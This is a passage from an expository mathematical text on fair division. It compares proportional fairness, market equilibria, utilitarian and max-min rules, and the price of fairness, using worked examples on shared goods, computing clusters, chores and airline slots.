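Scaling everyone's total to 1 first makes proportionality much easier to satisfy. For example, w(v) = −1/v then gives a proportional rule, but this rule can violate resource monotonicity. Suppose that Alice and Bob share a good equally, and a new good arrives that Bob values but goes entirely to other people. Bob's total rises, so all his scaled values shrink. The rule then divides the old good differently, and either Alice or Bob loses. The greatest product avoids this problem because it is scale-free.

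Within this family, the greatest-product rule is the only one that is proportional and resource-monotonic and always gives each player a unique value. The proof for scaled rules needs many other players, and Segal-Halevi and Sziklai leave open the case where the number of players has a fixed limit.

The table compares several rules under linear valuations. The two equalising rules are versions like Imai's, which don't waste goods.

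| Rule | Pareto optimal | Proportional | Envy-free | Resource-monotonic | Population-monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal values | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal relative gains | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Greatest sum | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Greatest sum, totals scaled to 1 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Equal split of every good | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

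The equal split satisfies every criterion except Pareto optimality, so monotonicity and fairness are easy to combine if waste doesn't matter. The equal split is not in the family of rules that Segal-Halevi and Sziklai studied, because those rules maximise an increasing function of the values, which always gives a Pareto optimal allocation.

### Complements

Extra supply can hurt a player with a Leontief valuation, as in Moulin's cocktail example. Another player's departure can hurt them too. Ghodsi and colleagues list this as a drawback of CEEI for computing clusters, where the set of users can change every time a job finishes.

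Suppose that three teams share a cluster. The research team values a fraction p of the processor time and a fraction m of the memory at min(p, m), the database team values them at min(2p, m/2), and the rendering team values them at p. The database team therefore needs a fraction of the memory four times as large as its fraction of the processor time, and the rendering team needs no memory.

| Team | PF value, all three teams | PF value after rendering leaves |
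|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Database | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Rendering | 0.50 | – |

The database team loses a quarter of its value because another team left. With all three teams present, the processor costs 2 tokens and the memory costs 1. The departure leaves a surplus of processor time, which becomes free, just as liquor B did in the cocktail example. The research team then spends its whole token on memory, and the price of memory doubles. The database team saves a little on processor time but loses much more on memory.

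The example also shows where the proof for linear valuations breaks down. If a player with linear valuations buys a good after its price has risen, that player must have spent everything on goods whose prices rose before the change. The database team buys memory after its price has doubled, but it was also buying processor time before, because it can't use either without the other.

Dominant resource fairness, the rule that Ghodsi and colleagues propose, avoids the problem with departures. It equalizes the largest fraction of any resource that each team holds. In the example, it gives the three teams values of 0.44, 0.22 and 0.44, and the two that remain after the departure get 0.50 and 0.25, so neither loses. Ghodsi and colleagues show that no remaining team loses whenever every team needs some of every resource. The database team still does better under proportional fairness while all three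 teams are present, and equally well afterwards, so the departure only removes its advantage over dominant resource fairness. But under proportional fairness it would have a reason to keep the rendering team from leaving.

With complements, no rule can at once be Pareto optimal, guarantee everyone the value of a 1/n share of the goods, and be resource-monotonic, so switching rules doesn't solve the problem with extra supply. The cocktail example proves this. Jones's value is min(2a, b), Smith's is min(a, 2b), and there are 12 units of each liquor. An equal split gives each of them a value of 6, but both could have 8, so a Pareto optimal rule must give at least one of them more than 6.

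Suppose Smith has more than 6, and add 12 units of liquor B. An equal split of the new supply would be worth 12 to Jones, so the rule must give him at least 12, which takes at least 6 units of A. That leaves at most 6 units of A for Smith, so his value falls to 6 or less. If Jones had more than 6 instead, adding 12 units of A would have the same effect on him.

Land can cause similar trouble even when its parts have additive values. If each person can use only one connected plot, neighbouring strips become complements, since a strip is worth little to someone who can't join it to the rest of her land. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) shows that a rule that is always proportional and Pareto optimal can't then satisfy either kind of monotonicity.

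Milder complements don't always cause problems. A Cobb-Douglas player, for example, spends a fixed fraction of her token on each good, whatever the prices. Each player's fraction of a good therefore depends only on how much she and the others spend on it. If the supply of one good doubles, everyone who buys it gets twice as much and keeps the same amount of everything else. If a player leaves, the others divide her bundle, and none of them loses.

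## Valuations that are not homogeneous or not concave

So far, the PF condition, the greatest product of values and a CEEI have all given the same allocations. Concavity links the first two, and homogeneity of degree one links the last two. If either assumption fails, the three can give different allocations, and sometimes no PF allocation exists.

### Players with different degrees

Suppose two players share one good. The first values a fraction x at x, and the second values it at √x. If the first player gets x and the second gets the rest, the logarithm of the product is

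log x + ½·log(1 − x),

which is greatest at x = 2/3. The product therefore gives the first player two thirds of the good and the second player one third. In a CEEI, the good costs 2 tokens and each player has 1, so they get half each.

Both valuations are concave, so the division into two thirds and one third is also proportionally fair. If we start from equal halves and move a hundredth of the good from the second player to the first, the first player gains 2% and the second loses only about 1%.

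The equilibrium is different because it depends only on how each player ranks bundles, while the product also depends on which function we use to represent that ranking. A player buys the best bundle she can afford, which is the same whether we write her valuation as x or as √x. Taking the square root of Ben's valuation halved his weight in the product, and in general a player whose valuation has degree d has weight d. The product is therefore greatest at the equilibrium of a market in which her budget is d tokens. In the example, the budgets are 1 and ½, the good costs 1.5, and the players buy 2/3 and 1/3 of it. If everyone has the same degree, the weights are equal and maximizing the product gives the CEEI again.

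With unequal degrees, some of the earlier guarantees fail. The second player values her third of the good at 0.58, but she would value half at 0.71 and the first player's share at 0.82, so she would prefer an equal split and envies the first player. She still gets more than half of her value for the whole good, because the PF condition implies proportionality for any valuations.

Whether this outcome is reasonable depends on what the square root means. If it is only a way of writing down a ranking, it should not reduce the player's share, and we can square her valuation before dividing the good. If it measures something real, such as a crop that grows with the square root of the water it gets, her smaller share reflects the fact that she loses proportionally less when she gives up some of the good.

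### Valuations that are not concave

Three computing jobs share two machines, and each job can run on only one machine at a time. A job that gets a fraction a of one machine and a fraction b of the other has value max(a, b). This valuation is homogeneous of degree one but not concave.

At least two of the jobs must rely on the same machine, so their values add up to at most 1 and their product is at most ¼. The third job's value is at most 1, so the greatest product is ¼, with values of 1, ½ and ½. If we switch to the allocation with values ½, 1 and ½, the first job loses 50%, the second gains 100% and the third is unaffected. The proportional changes add up to +½, so the allocation with the greatest product fails the PF condition.

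No other allocation can meet the condition either. A PF allocation maximizes the product of the values, whatever the shape of the utility set, and every allocation that does so has the values 1, ½ and ½ in some order. There is also no CEEI, because with degree-one valuations a CEEI would be proportionally fair. Indeed, no prices clear the market. If one machine is cheaper, all three jobs demand that one. If both cost 1.5 tokens, each job demands two thirds of a machine, and no machine has room for two such jobs.

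Suppose two players divide one good and both value a fraction x at x². The product x²(1 − x)² is greatest when they get half each, which gives each a value of ¼. Giving the whole good to one player instead would raise her value by 300% and lower the other's by 100%, so again there is no PF allocation. The equal split is still a CEEI as well as the product maximizer, because both players rank bundles as they would with the valuation x.

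Nicosia and colleagues show that indivisible items cause the same problem. In one of their examples, two people pack items into a shared space, and the only sensible outcomes have values of the form (1, 0) and (ε, 2ε) for a small ε. With ε = 0.1, the second outcome has the greater product, but it isn't proportionally fair, because switching to the first would bring the first person a 900% gain and the second a 100% loss. In another example, the first person has two items that each fill half the space, and the second person has only tiny ones. Packing one big item and the tiny ones is proportionally fair, because replacing the tiny items with the other big one would bring the first person a 100% gain and the second a 100% loss, which cancel out.

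A PF allocation can exist without convexity. Suppose there are two jobs and two machines, and each job gets its own machine, for a value of 1. Neither job's value can exceed 1, so no other allocation can raise the sum of the ratios of new to current value above 2.

Nicosia and colleagues also prove that a PF allocation must give every player the same value when the players are interchangeable, meaning that any list of possible values is still possible after the players swap places. If two players had different values, swapping them would produce ratios r and 1/r, which add up to more than 2. The three jobs therefore have no PF allocation, because their best equal outcome is ½ each, and one job could have a whole machine without lowering the others' values.

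Allowing lotteries can restore existence. *Sharing within limits* (2018), which studies service providers that pool part of their capacity, says the usual remedy for a non-convex utility set is to replace it with its convex hull, which also contains all mixtures of its points. If a draw decides which two of the three jobs get a whole machine, each job has an expected value of 2/3. The three values never add up to more than 2, so their ratios to 2/3 never add up to more than 3, and the lottery is proportionally fair. The two players with the valuation x² could toss a coin for the good, which raises each player's expected value from ¼ to ½.

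The lottery is fair only before the draw, though, and one job ends up with nothing. Using it also assumes that the players are indifferent between a 50% chance of a value of 1 and a certain value of ½, which may not be true. Without a lottery, a truthful mechanism whose guarantee relies on the PF condition can fail to meet that guarantee.

### Concave valuations that are not homogeneous

If valuations are concave but not homogeneous, a PF allocation still exists and maximizes the product of the players' values, and each player gets the same value in every PF allocation. But a PF allocation may be far from a CEEI.

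Suppose a processor team has no use for memory and values a fraction p of the processor time at p. A database team values a fraction m of the memory and a fraction p of the processor time at min(m, 0.99) + 0.01p. It can use up to 99% of the memory, and processor time is nearly worthless to it.

| | Processor team | Database team |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionally fair | 1 | 0.99 |
| CEEI | 0.5 | 0.995 |

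The PF allocation gives each team the resource it needs. In a CEEI, the memory has to be free, because nobody wants the last hundredth of it. The database team therefore spends its whole token on half of the processor time. This halves the processor team's value and raises the database team's by half a percent.

In the PF allocation, the multipliers of the Eisenberg-Gale program are 1 for processor time and 0 for memory. At those prices, the database team gets its memory for free and keeps its token. In a CEEI, the database team can use that token to outbid the processor team.

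Garg and colleagues proved that in any market equilibrium with concave valuations, the n-th root of the product of values is at least (1/e)^(1/e), or about 69%, of the greatest possible. Their proof works with any budgets, but it is easiest to follow when everyone has 1 token. Let cᵢ be the cost of player i's bundle in the PF allocation at the equilibrium prices. If cᵢ is at most 1, she can afford that bundle, so her equilibrium value is at least her PF value. If cᵢ is more than 1, she can afford a fraction 1/cᵢ of the bundle, which by concavity is worth at least 1/cᵢ of her PF value.

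Suppose k players are in the second group. All the costs sum to at most n, so by the AM-GM inequality the product of these k costs is at most (n/k)^k. Its n-th root is (n/k)^(k/n), which is at most e^(1/e) ≈ 1.44. For two players, the worst case is k = 1, which gives a bound of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. The two teams come close to this bound, at about 0.709.

The proof relies on homogeneity because it lets a player whose PF bundle costs only half a token double her value by buying twice as much, which would balance other players' losses in the product. If her valuation is concave but not homogeneous, a larger bundle may add nothing to her value.

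This bound is on the product, and a single player can do much worse. If there were nine database teams, each with its own kind of memory, all ten teams would spend their tokens on processor time, and the processor team would get a tenth of it instead of all of it. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that players are not guaranteed any constant fraction of their PF value in equilibrium.

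In the other direction, there is a guarantee for a large class of valuations. To define it, Garg and colleagues consider what a player would buy if she valued unspent tokens. Her Gale demand at given prices is the bundle y that maximises

log v(y) − (cost of y).

Every player gets such a bundle in the PF allocation, with the multipliers as prices. A player's valuation is Gale-substitutes if a fall in some prices never makes her demand more of the goods whose prices stayed the same. (The definition also covers changes in her budget and adds a condition for players who can be satiated.) For these valuations, each player's PF value is at least half of what she gets in *any* equilibrium. The class includes every sum of concave functions, one for each good, such as the database team's valuation.

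The factor of a half is the best possible. An example has ten players and ten goods. The first player values all ten goods equally, and the others value all but the first. Nobody has use for more than one unit of a good. In the PF allocation, everyone has a value of 1. But there is an equilibrium in which the first good is free and the others cost 10/9 each. The first player takes the free good and spends her token on 0.9 units of the others, for a value of 1.9. Only one unit of each good exists, so the limit of one unit never binds in a feasible allocation. Without the limit, though, she would demand an unlimited amount of the free good and the market couldn't clear.

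Outside this class, a player's PF value can be a much smaller fraction of their equilibrium value. Garg and colleagues construct a family of markets with complements. In the market with 10,101 players, one player has a value of 101 in an equilibrium and less than 12 in the PF allocation.

PF allocations are also nearly equilibria themselves. If a player spends s tokens in the PF allocation, the best bundle she could buy with a full token at the same prices is worth at most 2 − s times her PF value. This follows from the tangent-plane argument in the earlier proof of the equivalence with CEEI. Since she could afford any other player's bundle with a full token, she never values one at more than twice her own. The limit of two is again tight. Suppose two players share one good. The first has the valuation x, and the second has a valuation that rises to 1 over the first thousandth of the good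 and then has a slope of 1. The PF allocation gives the second player only that thousandth, which she values at 1, while she values the other player's share at 1.998.

The earlier proof of the core property enlarged a departing group's bundles and relied on homogeneity to enlarge their values by the same factor. Without homogeneity the property can fail, as the player with the valuation √x shows, who would rather take half of the good and leave. Ebadian and colleagues use a different version of the core property that still holds. A group of s of the n players can choose any allocation of the full supply, but each member's value for it is multiplied by s/n. The two versions coincide for homogeneous valuations.

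### Computing one or the other

The greatest product stays easy to compute for any concave valuations, but finding an equilibrium becomes PPAD-hard even when valuations are linear with a cap on the value from each good.

Even an approximate equilibrium can be hard to compute. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies valuations in which the returns from each good diminish in steps. It proves that the problem is PPAD-hard for any error below 1/11 when every player must get a best affordable bundle but supply and demand only have to match approximately. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the players' bundles fall short of the best. If an open conjecture about PPAD is true, this version is hard for some constant shortfall, even with equal budgets and capped linear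 valuations. It is easy for a shortfall of one half, which the PF allocation achieves.

There can also be many equilibria. If the database team could use all of the memory instead of 99% of it, any memory price from 0 to 1 would support an equilibrium, and the processor team's value would range from 0.5 to 1. Garg and colleagues suggest using the PF allocation to avoid having to choose among equilibria.

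That is a strong practical argument, but it has a drawback. Homogeneous valuations with the same ranking differ only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect which division maximises the product. Other rankings have no such standard form, so someone has to decide how quickly a player's returns diminish, and the division depends on that choice. A CEEI depends only on the rankings, and it leaves nobody envious. In a 2016 paper, Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out that economists writing on fair division four decades earlier insisted on much more general preferences, for which the link to the product is lost, and characterised the market rule by axioms instead.

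### Burdens instead of goods

Chores, night shifts and budget cuts also need dividing. Each player has a burden dᵢ instead of a value, and the players must take on all the chores between them, since they can't throw any away. A market can still divide the chores. Each chore pays a price, and each player picks the least burdensome bundle that earns the 1 token she needs.

Maximizing the product of utilities has no direct counterpart for chores. Minimizing the product of burdens gives zero, because one player can be left with nothing to do. Maximizing it over all allocations may assign chores to the people who hate them most. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that the equilibria are the critical points of the product among Pareto optimal allocations that give everyone a positive burden. These points can be local maxima, local minima or neither.

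The PF condition carries over more neatly. Let x* be an equilibrium and x′ another allocation, in which player i's chores would earn cᵢ tokens. Scaled to earn exactly 1 token, those chores would be at least as burdensome as the ones she chose, so with homogeneous burdens dᵢ(x′)/dᵢ(x*) ≥ cᵢ. The players earn n tokens in total, and therefore

Σᵢ dᵢ(x′)/dᵢ(x*) ≥ n.

So no change can bring proportional reductions in burden that outweigh the proportional increases. But the inequality is now reversed, so two of the earlier proofs fail. The first used the fact that if the average ratio is at most 1, so is the product of the ratios, but an average of *at least* 1 does not bound the product. The second, which showed that PF values are unique, relied on s + 1/s being at least 2 while the condition required the sum of these terms over all players to be at most 2n. Now the condition requires the sum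 to be at least 2n, which is always true.

In an example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues, two people divide three chores. Chores a, b and c are burdens of 1, 3 and 1 for the first person and 2, 1 and 1 for the second. The example has four sets of equilibrium burdens.

| First person does | Second person does | Burdens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b and c | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| a and half of c | b and half of c | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 |
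| a and c | b | 2 and 1 | 2 |
| a, c and a sixth of b | five sixths of b | 2.5 and 0.83 | 2.08 |

All four are Pareto optimal and envy-free, but the first person's burden is two and a half times as large in the last row as in the first. In a plot of the possible burdens, the boundary and the curves of constant product both bend towards the origin, so they can touch in several places. With goods, they bend in opposite directions and touch only once. The number of equilibria can grow exponentially, and an example with six people and five chores has 31.

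Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the equilibrium with the greatest product, which is the second row here. With linear burdens it is almost always unique, but a small change in someone's reported burdens can change the division abruptly. With four or more people and at least two chores, every rule that always picks a single Pareto optimal, envy-free outcome must also sometimes change abruptly.

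Less work can also make someone worse off. Suppose chores a and b are burdens of 1 and 4 for one person and 4 and 1 for another. If each does the chore they mind less, both have a burden of 1, so under any Pareto optimal rule at least one of them has a burden of at most 1. Suppose this is the first person, and chore a shrinks to a ninth of its size. An equal split would now give the second person a burden of about 0.72. If the rule guarantees that nobody does worse than under an equal split, she can do at most about 72% of b. The first person must then do at least 28% of it, and his burden rises to at least 1.11. So no rule for chores can combine Pareto optimality, this guarantee and resource monotonicity, even with linear burdens, whereas proportional fairness combines all three for goods with linear valuations.

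We could treat being excused from a chore as a good. Among n people, each chore creates n − 1 units of exemption, but nobody can use more than one unit. This limit is a form of satiation, so valuations of the exemptions aren't homogeneous. Bogomolnaia and colleagues attribute the difference between goods and chores to these limits.

When a partnership breaks up, the partners may have both assets and debts to divide. If some allocation leaves everyone who could gain from the division with a positive value, and everyone else at zero, the product rule works as usual and the values are unique. If everyone must end up below zero, the problem behaves like one with chores only. In the borderline case, everyone gets zero. In the example with three chores, suppose c becomes an asset worth the same amount to both people. The product rule then works as usual if c is worth more than 2, and the problem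 behaves like one with chores only if c is worth less.

In November 2026, two papers independently proved that finding an exact equilibrium in the market for chores is CLS-complete, even with linear burdens: *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores* (Kroer, Mehta and Nan, 2026). An efficient algorithm for this problem would therefore give one for every other problem in the class CLS, such as finding a critical point of a quadratic function on a box, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Exact equilibria are easy to compute for goods with linear valuations.

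Approximate equilibria can be computed efficiently. *Competitive Equilibrium with Chores* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for equal incomes whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of players and the square of the number of chores. *Competitive Equilibrium for Chores* (2024) uses a faster method based on linear programs. Exact equilibria can also be found efficiently in some special cases. Kroer and colleagues give an algorithm for burdens that form a matrix of rank two, for example when a chore's burden depends only on how long and how heavy it is, and people differ in how much each of these matters to them.

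## Proportional fairness and the sum of values

The utilitarian rule picks the allocation with the greatest sum of values, Σᵢ vᵢ(x). Managers often aim for this without naming it. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) gives the examples of an air traffic authority that minimises the total cost of delays and an organ bank that maximises the years of life its transplants add. Unlike proportional fairness, the utilitarian rule needs a common unit for everybody's values, so the choice between them depends largely on whether such a unit exists.

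### How each rule assigns a good

With linear valuations, the sum of values is Σⱼ Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is player i's value for the whole of good j. The utilitarian rule can therefore give each good to the player with the highest wᵢⱼ, regardless of what else she receives.

By the formula for the market prices, proportional fairness gives a good only to players with the highest ratio wᵢⱼ/vᵢ(x*). A player with a higher total value must therefore value a good more to get any of it. If Ann's total value is twice Ben's, she gets part of a good only if she values it at least twice as much as he does.

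In the example, the utilitarian rule gives good A to Ann, because 0.9 is more than 0.6, and good B to Ben, because 0.4 is more than 0.1. At that allocation, Ann's ratio for good A is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and Ben's is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the proportionally fair allocation gives Ben enough of A to make both ratios 1.2.

Max-min fairness goes further and makes the smallest value as large as possible. For Ann and Ben, this means equal values.

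| Rule | Ann's value | Ben's value | Total | Ben's value for Ann's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest sum | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Proportional fairness | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Max-min fairness | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

When the division maximizes the sum of values, Ben gets less than half of his total value and envies Ann. The result can be much worse with more players, because a player gets nothing if every good is worth slightly more to someone else.

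### Choosing a unit

These totals are meaningful only because we scaled both players' valuations. When we multiplied Ben's values by ten earlier, maximizing the sum gave him everything. *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which one person values each of ten indivisible goods at 1 and another values each at 1 billion. Maximizing the sum gives all ten goods to the second person. Max-min fairness gives the first person nine, and maximizing the product gives each person five.

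A utilitarian can fix this by normalising, or scaling everybody's values to a common standard before adding them up. The best-known version is relative utilitarianism, which sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) lists three derivations of it from axioms, published between 1998 and 2000. For homogeneous valuations, the worst outcome is getting nothing and the best is getting everything, so this is the same as setting each player's total value to 1.

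*Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (2015) describes another standard, which sets a person's best single item to 1 and her worst to 0. It suits problems where everybody gets exactly one item. The closest equivalent for divisible goods is to set each player's best good to 1. *Quantifying Inefficiency* also mentions a proposal to scale utilities so that a little extra consumption is worth the same to everybody at the poverty line.

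To see how much the standard matters, suppose we add a good C. Ann values it at 0.6, on the same scale as her 0.9 and 0.1, and Ben doesn't want it. Every rule in the table below gives C to Ann and B to Ben, so the rules can differ only in how they divide A.

| Rule | Who gets A without C | Who gets A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest sum, original units | Ann | Ann |
| Greatest sum, totals set to 1 | Ann | Ben |
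| Greatest sum, best good set to 1 | Tie | Tie |
| Proportional fairness | Ann 5/6, Ben 1/6 | Half each |

Ann's values total 1.6, so rescaling each person's values to total 1 reduces her value for A from 0.9 to about 0.56. That is less than Ben's 0.6, so he gets all of A. In the original units, the value of what Ann receives falls from 0.9 to 0.6 because a good that only she wants was added.

Good C also changes how proportional fairness divides A, since Ann is now better off and her claim to A is weaker. But her value still rises from 0.75 to 1.05, and Ben's rises from 0.5 to 0.7. As we saw earlier, adding goods never makes anyone worse off under proportional fairness when valuations are linear.

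Setting the best good to 1 has a different problem, which is that the result can depend on how the goods are listed. A is the favourite of both players, so both now value it at 1, and every way of dividing it gives the same sum. Suppose we return to the two original goods but list A as two separate goods, each half the size. Ann's best good is then half of A, worth 0.45 to her, and Ben's is B, worth 0.4. After scaling, each half of A is worth 1 to Ann and 0.75 to Ben, so the rule gives her both halves.

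Normalised sums are reasonably defensible as a measuring tool. Aziz proves that if an outcome reaches a fraction α of the greatest normalised sum, no other outcome can multiply everyone's value by more than 1/α. The equal split has a sum of 1, which is 77% of the greatest sum, 1.3, so no other allocation could make both Ann and Ben more than 30% better off. Because this limit is a percentage, it still holds if the units are later changed.

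### One family, three rules

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, sought a compromise between treating a network's users equally and making full use of its capacity. In Massoulié's two-link network, maximizing the total data rate leaves the user who needs both links with nothing and gives the other two a rate of 1 each. Max-min fairness gives all three a rate of ½, although the user who needs both links takes up twice as much capacity as each of the others.

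Their solution has a single parameter α. In terms of players' values, the α-fair rule maximises

Σᵢ vᵢ(x)^(1−α)/(1−α) if α ≠ 1, and Σᵢ log vᵢ(x) if α = 1.

For concave valuations, this is equivalent to a more general form of the PF condition:

Σᵢ [vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x*)] / vᵢ(x*)^α ≤ 0 for every feasible x′.

Setting α = 0 gives the utilitarian rule, which adds up plain gains and losses, and setting α = 1 gives proportional fairness. Mo and Walrand proved that the allocation approaches max-min fairness as α goes to infinity.

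With linear valuations, this happens because each good goes to the players with the highest wᵢⱼ/vᵢ(x*)^α. If Ben has half as much value as Ann, his wᵢⱼ counts 2^α times as much as hers. This factor is 2 for α = 1 and 1,024 for α = 10, so at α = 10 almost any gain for Ben outweighs a loss for Ann.

For Ann and Ben, the family gives these values:

| α | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greatest sum) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
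| ½ | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1.21 |
| Limit at infinity (max-min) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Moulin derives the formula from a few requirements on how to rank lists of values. The ranking should be continuous, treat the players alike and place more value above less. It also shouldn't depend on players who get the same value in both of the outcomes being compared, so it must add up some function g of each player's value. Multiplying *everybody's* values by the same number shouldn't change the ranking, which leaves only powers and the logarithm. Finally, moving value from a richer player to a poorer one, without changing the total or widening the gap between them, should never make things worse. This excludes negative α, such as the sum of squares, which for a fixed total is largest when one person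 gets everything.

Further requirements then single out each of the three rules.

- The sum is the only one that stays the same when we add a constant to one player's values.
- The product, as we saw earlier, is the only one that stays the same when we multiply one player's values by a constant.
- Max-min fairness, in the version that goes on to raise the second-smallest value and so on, is the only one that respects the transfer principle and depends solely on who is better off than whom.

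The utilitarian rule requires a common unit for measuring players' values, but not a common zero. Proportional fairness can be applied without a common unit, as long as it is specified what counts as zero for each player.

Normalising each player's total value to 1 makes the whole family scale-free. Eckart and colleagues show which of the normalised rules are fair when valuations are linear. Every rule with α ≥ 1 gives each player at least 1/n of her total value. For every α below 1, there is an example with two players and two goods where one player gets less than that. Only the rule with α = 1 always prevents envy. Proportional fairness (α = 1) is therefore the closest rule in this family to the utilitarian rule that still guarantees proportionality.

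### Comparing one person's gains with another's

Suppose you can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert and want to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses this example to show that people compare each other's gains all the time. Some economists call such comparisons meaningless because nobody can look into another person's mind. Harsanyi replies that people's satisfactions depend on their circumstances and on psychological traits, which come from their genes, upbringing and experience. If we knew the laws connecting satisfaction to these factors, we could work out how much each friend would enjoy the concert. We know very little about those laws, so our comparisons will often be wrong, especially for people from other cultures, but that doesn't make them meaningless.

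He admits that some cases may be hopeless. If a group of people claim to greatly enjoy a very esoteric kind of abstract art, an outsider may have no way to tell whether they do or are deceiving themselves. He thinks few important decisions depend on cases like this.

In 1955, Harsanyi also gave a positive argument for the sum, which *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes. If you had to choose an allocation with an equal chance of being any of the people in it, and you were rational, you would maximise your expected utility, which is the average of everybody's utilities. With an even chance of being Ann or Ben, your expected utility would be 0.65 under the greatest sum, 0.625 under proportional fairness and 0.6 under max-min fairness.

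This is a strong argument if the utilities are already comparable, but it can't make them so. If we multiply Ben's values by ten, the same reasoning favours giving him everything. Harsanyi's laws of psychology might settle the right scale, but Ann's and Ben's reports can't. (Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls raised a separate objection, that utilities of this kind reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi disagreed.)

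The utilitarian rule is most convincing when there is an obvious common measure. Moulin imagines five sinking boats, of which a rescuer can help only one, and thinks nobody would hesitate to help the one with the most people. With just two boats, carrying 60 and 40 people, the utilitarian rule saves the 60. If each person's value is her chance of rescue, proportional fairness helps the fuller boat with probability 0.6 and saves 52 people on average, while max-min fairness tosses a coin and saves 50 on average. I think most people would find a lottery hard to defend here.

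Kidney transplants are less clear-cut. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, 43,617 new patients joined the waiting list in 2021 and 25,490 transplants took place. Doctors measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. *Tight Bounds* argues that we can't rescale such values freely, so the earlier objection about the two patients and the vitamin applies here too, because a scale-free rule ignores whether a transplant adds one year to somebody's life or ten. But a policy that only maximises the total can disadvantage whole groups of patients because they would gain fewer years.

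Even when people's values have a common measure, the greatest sum isn't always fair. In another of Moulin's examples, two people each have 20 hours to split between leisure and growing corn. Both want corn and leisure in equal amounts, and an hour's work produces one unit of corn. Each works for 10 hours and gets a value of 10. Then one of them becomes twice as productive.

| Rule | Talented worker | Other worker | Total |
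|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest sum | 6.7 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Proportional fairness | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Max-min fairness | 12 | 12 | 24 |

When the sum of values is maximized, the talented worker does all the work and is worse off than before gaining the new skill. Moulin calls this the slavery of the talented. He considers proportional fairness a milder version of this, because the worker gains nothing from the skill.

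Values in a common unit can still reflect differences that are irrelevant to fairness. Moulin describes two companies that share a shop, which they can set up in three ways. The first company's yearly sales would be 60, 50 or 30 thousand dollars respectively, and the second's would be 80, 110 or 150 thousand. The third set-up has the greatest total sales but is the worst for the smaller company. Dollars are comparable, but Moulin argues that the relative size of the two businesses is irrelevant to a fair compromise. If we instead maximise the product of the two companies' gains over their lowest sales figures, the shop spends seven eighths of the year in the second set-up and one eighth in the third.

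Value can also have more than one reasonable unit. Bertsimas and colleagues studied how the US aviation authority could reassign take-off and landing slots among four airlines in bad weather. An airline's value was the delay it saved compared with the existing policy, which follows the original schedule. They measured this in both minutes of flight delay and minutes of passenger delay. The table gives their results for 13 May 2005.

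| Airline | Greatest sum, flight minutes | PF, flight minutes | Greatest sum, thousand passenger minutes | PF, thousand passenger minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 892.5 | 0 | 75.9 |
| 2 | 990 | 922.5 | 0 | 78.4 |
| 3 | 990 | 922.5 | 269.7 | 125.6 |
| 4 | 2,250 | 1,215 | 306.0 | 165.1 |
| Total | 4,230 | 3,952.5 | 575.7 | 445.0 |

Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two. If we count passengers instead of flights, the division with the greatest sum leaves airline 2 with no savings and gives airline 3 more. The proportionally fair savings don't change, because each airline's passenger figure is its flight figure multiplied by a constant, about 85 for airlines 1 and 2 and about 136 for airlines 3 and 4. But proportional fairness saves 7% less delay than the greatest sum if we count flights and 23% less if we count passengers.

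## How much total welfare proportional fairness gives up

For Ann and Ben, the proportionally fair allocation has a total value of 1.25, while the greatest possible total is 1.30. Proportional fairness therefore gives up 0.05/1.30, or 3.8%, of the greatest total. This percentage is the price of fairness:

(greatest total − PF total) / greatest total.

The PF allocation doesn't depend on the units used for each player's values, but how much total welfare it gives up does, because total welfare adds up different players' values. Most results therefore use a scale on which each player's greatest possible value is 1, as we did for Ann and Ben.

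Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis coined the term in 2011. They proved that if the utility set is convex and every player's greatest value is 1, the loss with n players is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

This limit is 8.6% for two players, 25% for four and 81% for a hundred.

### Why the loss has a limit

Write vᵢ for player i's PF value. By the ratio form of the PF condition, every possible list of values u satisfies

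Σᵢ uᵢ/vᵢ ≤ n,

so the utility set lies on or below the flat surface we met earlier. Now enlarge the set by adding every list of values below this surface in which nobody has more than 1. As *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows, the PF values stay the same, because they still meet the condition. The greatest total can only rise. The enlarged set therefore has at least as large a loss as the original one, and we can look for the worst case among enlarged sets alone.

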